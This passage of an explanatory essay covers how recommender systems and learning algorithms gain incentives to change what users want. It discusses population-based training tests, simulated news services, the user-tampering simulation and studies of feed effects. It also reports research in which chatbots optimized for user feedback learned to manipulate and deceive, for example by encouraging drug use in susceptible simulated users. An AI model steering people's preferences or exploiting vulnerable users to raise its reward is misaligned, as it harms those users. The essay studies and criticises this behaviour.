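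A prediction just above 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the average error at the current step and removes σ² from the error at the next step. If σ² is greater than 0.25, a learner that always makes this bad prediction has a lower total error than one that always gives its best estimate. Like the news app, the first learner scores better because the data have become easier to predict.

Ordinary training also passed this test. Every update moves the prediction for y₂ towards zero because that lowers the current error. Whether y₁ becomes easier to predict at the next step doesn't affect the update. With PBT and a large population, learners often overestimated y₂.

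### Why the hidden incentive came back

PBT can reveal the incentive because it evaluates learners over a longer period than their own training does. A learner's score at the end of an interval depends partly on what it did earlier in the interval. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer period were responsible.

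PBT, however, produced cooperation even when T was 1 and no period longer than one step was involved. The cause seems to be a correlation between a learner's present and past actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the last step, so cooperators tend to be in the more favourable situation, and PBT copies the learners that score well.

In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, five learners always cooperate and earn 0 each, until one of them switches to defecting. It earns ½, so PBT replaces one of the others with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns ½, because the last move in the place it took over was cooperation, while the original defector earns −½. One step later both defectors earn −½ and the three cooperators still earn 0, so PBT begins to replace the defectors with cooperators. No part of this procedure predicts future rewards, but cooperation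 spreads because defecting lowers a learner's reward at the next step.

The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained learners with a form of Q-learning that, with γ = 0, averages the rewards that have followed each action. The learner picks the action with the higher average 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect.

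But the learner usually repeats its last action. During a run of cooperation, nearly every cooperative move follows another one and earns 0 instead of −1. An occasional random defection earns ½, which can raise the average for defecting until the learner switches to it. Repeated defection then earns −½ per step, which lowers that average until the learner returns to cooperating. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

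Of 30 runs, including those five, ten failed in this way, and some failures persisted in much longer runs. However, the researchers had set the previous move to "cooperate" and given the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without a start of this kind, every learner ended up defecting. The Q-learning result therefore shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often a real system would fail.

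### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news recommender, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the system picks an article for the top position, and the reader clicks an article based on her interests. Readers of her type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article (covariate shift), and their interest in its topic grows slightly (concept shift).

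The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and repeated every trial with population-based training (PBT), which replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

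The simulated readers change by design, so the test is whether the outer loop added to that shift. Faster learning could explain some of the difference, because a system that quickly finds what readers like will also change them sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, those trained with PBT caused less shift than the others, and above 60% they caused more. They conclude that only fairly accurate learners could take advantage of the incentive.

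This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide. The comparison averages over all trials and time steps, so learners with equal accuracy may have been at different stages of a run. The pattern also held only when the reader types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests. Real users may not meet either condition.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which keeps several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the higher next reward goes to whichever learner takes its place, so the outer loop no longer credits the first learner for it. If there are more environment copies than steps between PBT's rounds of copying learners, no learner returns to an earlier environment before PBT scores it.

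Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without PBT. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with copying at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs.

Moving learners between copies of the environment did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies diverge. After a while one copy has mostly sports readers and another mostly politics readers, so a learner that moves between them faces a different task each time. Separate groups of real users would diverge in the same way.

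Even if context swapping worked on a real platform, it would have a serious drawback. Unlike a holdout experiment, it moves people between designs so that slow effects are not credited to any one design. This would hide the reward for making users more predictable, but also the benefits of sending fewer pointless notifications or demoting clickbait.

### The outer loop on a real platform

Few recommenders are trained exactly as in PBT, but platforms also try several versions of a system and keep the ones with the best results. The parts of the two processes correspond roughly as follows.

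| Population-based training | A platform |
|---|---|
| Inner loop trains each learner on its present error | Training fits a ranker to clicks and watch time |
| Many learners run side by side | A/B tests run several versions on different users |
| A score at the end of each interval | Retention, activity or satisfaction at the end of a test |
| Copies of the best replace the worst | The company launches the winning version |

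Retraining belongs in the inner loop. It carries any shift forward into the next model without comparing the effects of different models. That comparison happens in tuning and launch decisions. In the guitar example, suppose the platform is using the stable prediction of 0.4 and tests two lower predictions on separate groups of users.

| Predicted chance of a click | Error on the first day | Error once users have adjusted |
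|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the platform chooses the most accurate model, a one-day test selects the stable model, but a test long enough for users' tastes to change selects the model that makes people lose interest in the guitar. If the platform chose by clicks instead, a long test would select the model with the highest prediction, which makes people like guitar videos more. An outer loop can therefore select for different changes in users depending on its metric.

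Companies have run such loops for years. According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), the company's engineers tuned some of their ranking weights by hand, using A/B tests to find the settings that produced the most engagement. Language models have recently taken over much of this work. *RecHarness* (2026) describes four other systems, including one at Google, in which language models propose, build and evaluate improvements to recommenders.

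The clearest published case is at YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two loops. In the fast loop, language models propose changes to how the ranker learns, how its network is built or what reward it receives, and score them on logged data. The slow loop picks the most promising changes for live tests and records their effect on the company's main metrics. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. People supply the first research idea and review the final results.

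One of its successes fits the outer-loop argument closely. Engineers had spent several months tuning some settings of the reward without finding values that improved both YouTube as a whole and the page in question. The slow loop found values for four settings in two weeks, using only the results of live tests. The main metric rose by 0.05% for YouTube as a whole and by 0.21% for that page. An automatic outer loop can therefore improve live metrics by changing what the inner loop optimizes, but it is unclear from these results whether any of the gain came from changing users.

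Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, uses a similar system to set the weights that combine a ranker's predictions into one score. In *AgenticRecTune*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the system to learn directly from live A/B tests, because training labels such as clicks are imperfect stand-ins for goals such as daily active users or long-term retention.

Pinterest's new method also resembles PBT in that it selects among a model's parameters as well as its settings. In *Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model directly edited the parameters of an image-search recommender and kept the edits that worked best. Automatic searches tried about 190,000 candidates and scored them on logs from past days. An edited model cannot change an existing log, so these searches could not reward a candidate for shifting users. Only the later live tests could do that,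 and engineers chose which candidates to test and launch.

### What live tests can select for

An outer loop can favour ADS only if the versions it compares change users by different amounts and those changes affect the results before the test ends. Both conditions are plausible, but the second is hard to meet in ordinary A/B tests.

A test with few users produces only part of the shift that a full launch would. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this at the gaming platform Roblox. When a small group gets a new version, most of the training data still comes from people on the old one, and creators have little reason to adapt. Tests of a new thumbnail format found no clear effect before launch, but later analyses found a gain. Changes to the ranking objective also had larger benefits after launch than before. This evidence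 is only suggestive, because comparisons made after a launch are open to other explanations. If this account is right, a platform's tests only weakly favor versions that cause ADS, but each launch may shift users more than the test indicated.

Most of the effects a small test misses pass through shared data, creators or other users. If a version of the recommender gradually changes a viewer's taste for prank videos, that change also happens in the test group if the test lasts long enough.

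Changes in who uses a service may take even longer to appear. In one of Ma's simulations, a new algorithm eventually shrank the audience, but the number of users stayed above its old level until the seventh period. A one-period test would have evaluated the new algorithm on an audience that the old one had shaped. Platforms have good reasons to want longer tests and better forecasts of retention, but both would make these effects easier to measure and therefore easier to select for.

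The choice of metric also matters. The simulated news service selected learners by accuracy, which can rise when hard-to-predict readers leave, whereas platforms mostly select versions by engagement, retention or satisfaction. A metric that totals activity across everyone originally assigned to a version would penalize driving people away but still reward turning them into heavier users. An average per active user would exclude people who had left, making it more like the simulation's accuracy score.

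Platforms may be more exposed than the unit tests suggest in one respect, because training does not correct the weights in a ranking formula. In the unit tests, the inner loop keeps pushing each learner back towards defection between rounds of copying, which would explain why longer intervals led to fewer failures. But if a test leads a company to raise the weight of a like from 4 to 12, training the prediction model on more clicks will not move it back. Small effects could therefore accumulate over many launches, even if each round takes weeks.

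### Evidence since 2020

The argument goes back to a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, but direct tests of it are still rare. Evan Hubinger has released code that replicates parts of the dilemma test. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the original researchers, proposes that others try the dilemma on language models but reports no results. It also notes that the test is meant for learning algorithms, so it is unclear how to apply it to a finished model. Work on performative prediction has grown much faster, but it mainly concerns the shift itself and how to train under it.

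No published experiment has yet shown a real platform choosing a version of its recommender because of how that version changed users. Such an experiment would be very hard for outsiders to run. Carroll and colleagues note that studying a deployed recommender usually requires the company's permission, which companies rarely give when the findings could damage their reputation.

A company could look for this effect in its own data by giving both groups the same version after each of several hundred tests of its recommender, as Google did in its advertising studies. For each version tested, it could then measure the first-day effect on engagement and the difference in behaviour that remained after the switch. If, among versions with equal first-day effects, those that left users more engaged afterwards were more likely to be launched, the outer loop would be selecting for lasting changes in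 users.

That finding would not show that the changes were harmful, because a version that taught people to find better videos would also leave a lasting difference. The company would still have to ask users whether they were happy with the change.

Unlike the learners in the unit tests, the ranker inside YouTube's automated loop learns from rewards over a whole session, so it is not fully myopic. If an early video can change what a viewer wants later in the same session, the ranker's own training can reward that change even without an outer loop.

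## Why long-run optimization rewards changing what users want

An objective that adds up engagement over months gives a recommendation credit for everything that follows from it, including a change in the user. If a video leaves someone wanting more of what the app has plenty of, her extra viewing next month adds to that video's long-run value. Ordinary training can then reward the change directly, without any outer loop. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

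1. Recommendations affect what users want.
2. Some wants lead to more engagement than others.
3. The objective counts later engagement and puts no value, good or bad, on the change itself.
4. The learner can find the link between its recommendations and users' later wants, and can use it.

If all four premises hold, training favours recommendations that change users so that they engage more. The change may be good or bad for users, since none of the premises concerns their welfare. Each premise can hold more or less strongly, and the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest premise.

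### An item that builds a craving

Suppose the platform in the two-item example adds an item C. The user watches C for only 6 minutes per visit, but it builds a craving that brings her back the next day 95% of the time. She makes 1/0.05 = 20 visits on average and watches for 6/0.05 = 120 minutes in total. Suppose also that a visit changes her welfare by 0 if the app shows A, +2 if it shows B and −1 if it shows C, and that the platform can't observe these values.

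| Item | Minutes per visit | Chance of return | Average visits | Lifetime minutes | Worth of a visit to the user | Lifetime worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 90% | 10 | 80 | +2 | +20 |
| C | 6 | 95% | 20 | 120 | −1 | −20 |

A myopic system picks A, which leaves the user no better or worse off. A system that maximizes lifetime minutes picks C, which leaves her 20 points worse off. If the platform had only A and B, the second system would pick B and leave her 20 points better off.

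With a daily discount factor γ below about 0.77, the system picks A. Between 0.77 and about 0.91 it picks B, and above 0.91 it picks C. A longer horizon therefore helps the user up to a point and then harms her. An engineer couldn't use the log to find the range that is best for the user, because the log doesn't record what a visit is worth to her.

Longer tests would make things worse. After 14 days, the average user has watched for a total of 61.7 minutes if they started on B and 61.5 if they started on C, but from day 15 C is ahead. A company that runs a long holdout and counts total minutes would therefore launch C, the item that harms its users.

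These numbers are invented, and changing one of them reverses the result. If C brought people back because it taught them to love playing the guitar, and each visit were worth +2, the log would look the same, but the lifetime total would be +40, the best of the three.

The example also assumes that the craving affects the decision to open the app. The reflective self in the two-selves model would foresee a bad visit and stay away, but real users may not.

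### Evidence that recommendations change people

Some of the best evidence concerns habits. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that use is habit-forming. The effects of boosting sleep-reminder clips lasted long after the boost ended, although the clips may have revealed tastes that people already had.

Field experiments on feeds have mostly measured political opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations had the same political slant as the video they had just watched, and for the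 others, two did.

Compared with the balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Nearly all the effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of only 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same, and the increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

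The four experiments had nearly 9,000 participants, and the first three could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. This is strong evidence that one sitting of slanted recommendations has little effect on people's views. But the average sitting lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months of exposure or on a small group of susceptible people.

Longer exposure did change some political opinions among X users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, they were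 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty, hostility towards the other party and well-being did not change detectably.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Researchers working with Meta had found the same in 2020, when they replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following once it is off. After the experiment, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Even with the algorithm off, the first group's feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. An experiment that switches an algorithm off can therefore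 miss changes that the algorithm has already made.

The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, so personality may explain part of the difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. The results also depend on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023. They don't show that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because changing people's opinions made those people engage more.

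In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 1,256 X users before the 2024 American election. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. After a week, users who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

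In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking favoured posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. A broader index of polarization fell by 0.03 SD, and well-being did not change detectably. This study's extension had no more effect in six months than the other extension had in a week, so there is little sign that such effects build up over time. However, the two extensions altered feeds in different ways, and the one in this study could not change what people saw on their phones.

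These results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed can change people's politics at will. They are weaker evidence against the premise that recommendations affect what users want, because party loyalty is probably among the hardest things to change. None of these experiments tested whether people came to want more prank videos. The new follows on X are closer to the kind of change the argument depends on. The change was small, but it lasted and affected what those users saw next.

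### Which wants lead to more engagement

Some tastes lead to more viewing than others. A person who likes one long film a month will spend less time on a video app than a person who likes celebrity clips. Long-run optimization rewards shifting the first person's tastes toward the second's only if the shift adds more engagement than is lost in bringing it about.

A recommender optimized for long-run engagement might gain from making users more interested in politics. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues engaged more with political posts than with others. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the engagement-based ranking picked tweets that were 0.24 SD more partisan than the chronological ones. Someone who comes to care more about politics might therefore click and reply more.

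But the changes that critics fear most may not raise engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and changing the number of hostile posts had no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent. In the six-month test by Stray and colleagues, the less polarizing rankings cut use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X.

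Slanted recommendations had mixed effects on the YouTube-like site too. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, slanted recommendations kept political moderates who had started with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In another, they made moderates who had started with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes sooner. The argument therefore implies that long-run optimization will push users towards whichever desires raise engagement on a given platform, which could be hostility, calm or a taste for cooking videos.

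Most of this evidence compares posts, but the argument is about differences between people. A more direct test would change some users' feeds for a few months, return everyone to the same feed, and then compare how much the two groups used the app. The phone experiment came close by showing that a weaker habit leads to less use, though it changed people's habits with money rather than recommendations.

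### What the objective counts

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a causal diagram to show where the incentive to change users' interests comes from. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click an article on national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for each user's hidden interests. Those interests affect what the user clicks, and recommendations can change them.

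Once the diagram includes that variable, a recommendation can raise later reward in two ways. It can match the interests a user already has, as the designers intend, or it can change those interests so that later recommendations get more clicks. When γ = 0, the objective doesn't reward the change, because the extra clicks come later (though an outer loop may still select for it). With a long horizon, a click that comes from a changed interest counts as much as any other.

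The horizon has to be long enough for the gain from changing what a user wants to exceed the loss. Suppose a system can get someone to watch 25 minutes a day instead of 20, but only by first showing her videos she likes less, which loses 50 minutes of viewing in total. The extra five minutes a day make up for that loss after ten days. An objective that ends with the session never rewards the change, but one that covers a month does.

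Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves that a similar threshold exists for an AI advisor. In this model, a share ε of the user's behaviour follows the advice, and each message can change that share:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the next value of ε is 0.27. Building reliance lowers the advisor's reward now but gives it more influence later. In one worked example, the policy with the highest reward never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The model leaves out changes in what people want, so it supports the argument about recommenders only by analogy.

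Most of the deployed systems described earlier count rewards over a session or a few days, so they only partly fit the assumption of long-run optimization. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step. A short horizon gives a system little reward for slowly changing what users want, but it can still reward getting a viewer hooked on a series in one evening.

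Some objectives also include satisfaction, which would count against item C if users resented their craving. But users answer satisfaction surveys after they have changed, so the surveys would not penalize a change that users would have refused beforehand but are happy with now. Researchers have tried penalizing preference shifts in simulations, but the published accounts of these deployed systems describe no such penalty.

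### The user-tampering simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a small simulation to see whether a learner would find and use such an incentive. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point for each click. The five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
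|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the model, recommendations can change users in one way. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, until that chance reaches a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click right-wing articles after seeing left-wing ones, while the centrist user doesn't change.

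The learner uses Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so it weights all 30 steps almost equally. Its input is only the number of articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, not the click probabilities themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning over a neural-network version because the basic form provably converges on the best policy.

A rough calculation shows how a system can get more clicks by changing what a user wants. If it shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that it starts with seven right-wing articles, and each multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing ones by 1.1. Those seven get only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise that chance from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get about 17.3 clicks, for a total of 18.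 A myopic system would never show the first right-wing article, because it would get 0.1 clicks on average, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing one.

After training, the learner tampered with every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the sequence on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. It showed mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter, which they seldom clicked, and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same pattern appeared with users it hadn't trained on, such as one who started with a 0.5 chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 0.05 chance of clicking others.

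Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned a different policy in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. The centrist's case roughly matches that world, because nothing could change this user's preferences. For this user, the learner simply showed articles that matched those preferences.

The researchers built much of the result into the simulation by assuming that opposing articles polarize people, that the effect never fades and that nobody leaves in annoyance. They based the first assumption partly on a field experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which American partisans followed accounts from the other side. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a later review, polarization clearly increased only among the Republicans in that experiment, whereas the simulation assumes the effect for both sides. The learner itself worked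 out from clicks which side a user was on and when to switch from one source to the other.

The gain from tampering is also unclear. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learner with a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten articles, then uses whichever source has had the highest click rate. The two earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner repeatedly learned to tamper even though other policies did about as well. But the crude policy also polarizes users, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a policy could earn without changing users.

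The simulation shows that a learner can discover tampering when tampering works, but Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it is weaker evidence of what would happen on a real platform. Sparr (2022) followed up in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* by rewarding simulated recommenders for deliberately influencing users. Sparr also denies that the work proves such tampering is happening now.

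### Could a real system learn this?

Experiments with language models suggest that far more complex learners can also find such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get positive feedback from simulated users. When users in therapy-like chats rewarded encouragement, the chatbots learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the chatbots learned to identify them from the conversation and behaved appropriately with the rest. In another setting, the chatbots learned to push undecided users towards harmful actions, because users who acted had good experiences and gave higher ratings later in the chat. This setting matches the premise most closely, because the reward depended on changing what the user did, but the researchers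 built these reactions into the simulated users. The results also offer little evidence that long horizons cause the behaviour. It emerged with horizons of one or two steps and did not increase significantly with horizons of up to ten, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The problem is harder for a deployed recommender than in either kind of simulation. The effect of one video on a person is small and delayed, so noise can easily hide it, as in the Chocolate and Kale simulations. A learner would also have to show a user unpopular videos for some time before any benefit appeared, and a platform's log may contain few such sequences.

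If people tend to visit more often after watching a certain type of video, a model with a long horizon can learn from millions of users to give that type a higher value. It doesn't need a plan for each person or a representation of their cravings or interests to do this. Item C would be much easier to find than the strategy in the user-tampering simulation, because it brings people back the next day and the log records their return.

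Carroll and colleagues see some evidence that real systems have already learned to exploit users in a single step. Platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, as one would expect if their models had learned that such posts get clicks. Supply and demand could also explain why these posts spread. Slow changes in what people want would be harder to detect than clickbait, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such changes don't happen.

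### Influence, preference shift and manipulation

Influence is any effect a system has on what a person does, believes or wants. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or chooses, whether the cause is a feed or something else, such as a new job. Manipulation is a more serious charge, which Carroll and colleagues characterize by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They treat these four as components of a possible definition and discuss problems with each.

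A feed can have an incentive to influence people even if nobody planned it. For item C to succeed, the engineers only had to optimize the feed for lifetime minutes.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach its objective, which does not require a mind. This definition separates a reliable pattern from an accident, such as a random trial that happens to upset someone. One possible test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The simulated recommender seems to pass, because it polarized the users it could change and left the centrist alone. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a real feed, and trying would probably require access to the company's models.

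Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if she knows about it and agrees, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. Feeds tend to be covert because few users know how they work. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, about 74% of participants, including those whose feeds stayed the same, said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

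On one account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Item C harms its user by 40 points compared with seeing B, and by 20 points compared with having no app, if having no app is worth 0. On this account, C can harm her even if no one intends it to. But the size of the harm depends on the comparison, and it is hard to know what a real person would have wanted if her feed had been different.

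A feed could therefore meet all four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) without anyone planning it. In real feeds, the evidence is strongest for covertness and reasonable for incentive. Harm is plausible for some users, but the only evidence of intent comes from simulations.

The marks also have to occur together. A tutoring program that chooses maths exercises to improve a student's results has an incentive to change what she believes about maths, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. She can know this and sign up for that reason.

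## Telling harmful preference change from harmless, and designing against it

A music app plays a listener some jazz, and three months later she listens to little else. A sports app shows a man betting tips, and he now bets every evening. A news app moves a reader from mild political stories to harsher ones, which she comes to prefer. In each case, the app changed what the person wants, and engagement rose. Most people would welcome the taste for jazz and object to the gambling habit, but they would disagree about the news. A platform that wants to prevent only the harmful changes needs a standard for identifying them.

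### Judging by earlier or later preferences

Suppose the listener at first values an evening of pop at 5 and an evening of jazz at 2. After the change, she values pop at 4 and jazz at 8. By her earlier preferences, thirty evenings of jazz are worth 60 and thirty of pop are worth 150, so switching to jazz leaves her 90 worse off. By her later preferences, the jazz is worth 240 and the pop 120, so switching leaves her 120 better off. The same numbers describe the gambler if we replace pop with watching football and jazz with betting on it, so we can't tell the two cases apart by comparing earlier and later preferences.

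Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a formal model in which an AI system can influence a person's preferences. Two cases can have the same mathematical structure and still call for opposite verdicts. In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further video at +100. If a system scores every video by the preferences Bob has when he sees it, its total returns to zero with the second video and is positive by the third, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. A recommender that maximizes clicks over time uses roughly this standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

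Judging by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but it would also keep the listener on pop for life. This standard can also entrench preferences that a person would have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns. The standard can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

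Judging a change by a person's later preferences takes experience into account, since people often find out what they like by trying it. But by that standard, any change is acceptable if it makes the person happy with the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up happily eating fast food, which would have horrified her at the start.

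The paper compares eight standards and finds that each one either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious standard lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. That standard protects Bob, but it also rules out the jazz, because the listener earlier preferred pop. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists, but they take some comfort in people managing to help one another acceptably without one.

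### Preferences about preferences

The listener may have wished for years that she liked jazz, and the gambler may wish that he didn't enjoy betting. These wishes are meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, and they can distinguish two cases that look the same by the other standards. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a recommender needs to know them.

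| Change | By earlier preferences | By later preferences | By what the person wants to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to like jazz | Loss | Gain | Gain, if she hoped to like it |
| A growing gambling habit | Loss | Gain | Loss, if he wishes he didn't enjoy it |
| A taste for harsher political news | Loss | Gain | Unclear |

People also care how their preferences change. The listener might be pleased to have learned to like jazz by exploring it, but resent finding out that an app had steered her toward it for months to sell concert tickets. Ashton and Franklin regard the first change as self-development and the second as manipulation, because she never gave permission for it.

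This standard doesn't settle the news reader's case if her meta-preferences changed along with her taste in news. Before the change she may have wanted to stay calm and fair-minded, but afterwards she may be proud of her anger and think her earlier self naive. Someone still has to decide which version of her to believe. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they acknowledge that a recommender could target meta-preferences too.

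They propose asking for consent before showing something that is likely to change a person, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This suits someone who signs up for an introduction to jazz. But the platform could ask the news reader for consent only if it knew in advance how months of its recommendations would change her.

### Forecasting the effect of a new recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose making such a forecast before a company launches a new policy. Logs don't record preferences, so the researchers assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item on offer. They then train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from her history. Training adjusts the network when its estimates, put through the choice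 model, make her actual next choice unlikely.

To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers start from a user's history and let the policy pick a list of items. They use the trained network to simulate the user's choice from that list, add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat. Averaging many runs shows how the user's preferences would probably drift. Lankireddy and colleagues note that researchers can also take models of preference change from psychology or from work on how opinions spread. Learning the model from logs avoids assuming one of these in advance.

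Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also describe how to simulate a user's preferences from the time she joined. One network estimates what she wanted then from her later choices, and another simulates how her preferences would have developed under a different policy. This matters for long-standing users, whose preferences the old recommender may already have changed.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

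Predicting that a user's preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measure how far a policy departs from two preference paths they somewhat trust, which they call "safe shifts", without trying to define bad changes. In the first, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the second, which they call the natural preference shift, her preferences change as they would if the platform recommended items at random.

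Let u_t be the user's preferences at step t under the new policy, and let x_t be the item she picks. Each is a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives her engagement, written x_t · u_t. It is high when the item has the features she likes. The distance from a safe path is

D = sum over steps of the average of (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

where u_t^safe stands for her preferences on that path. D therefore measures how much more engaging the items are for the person the policy has produced than they would have been for the person on the safe path.

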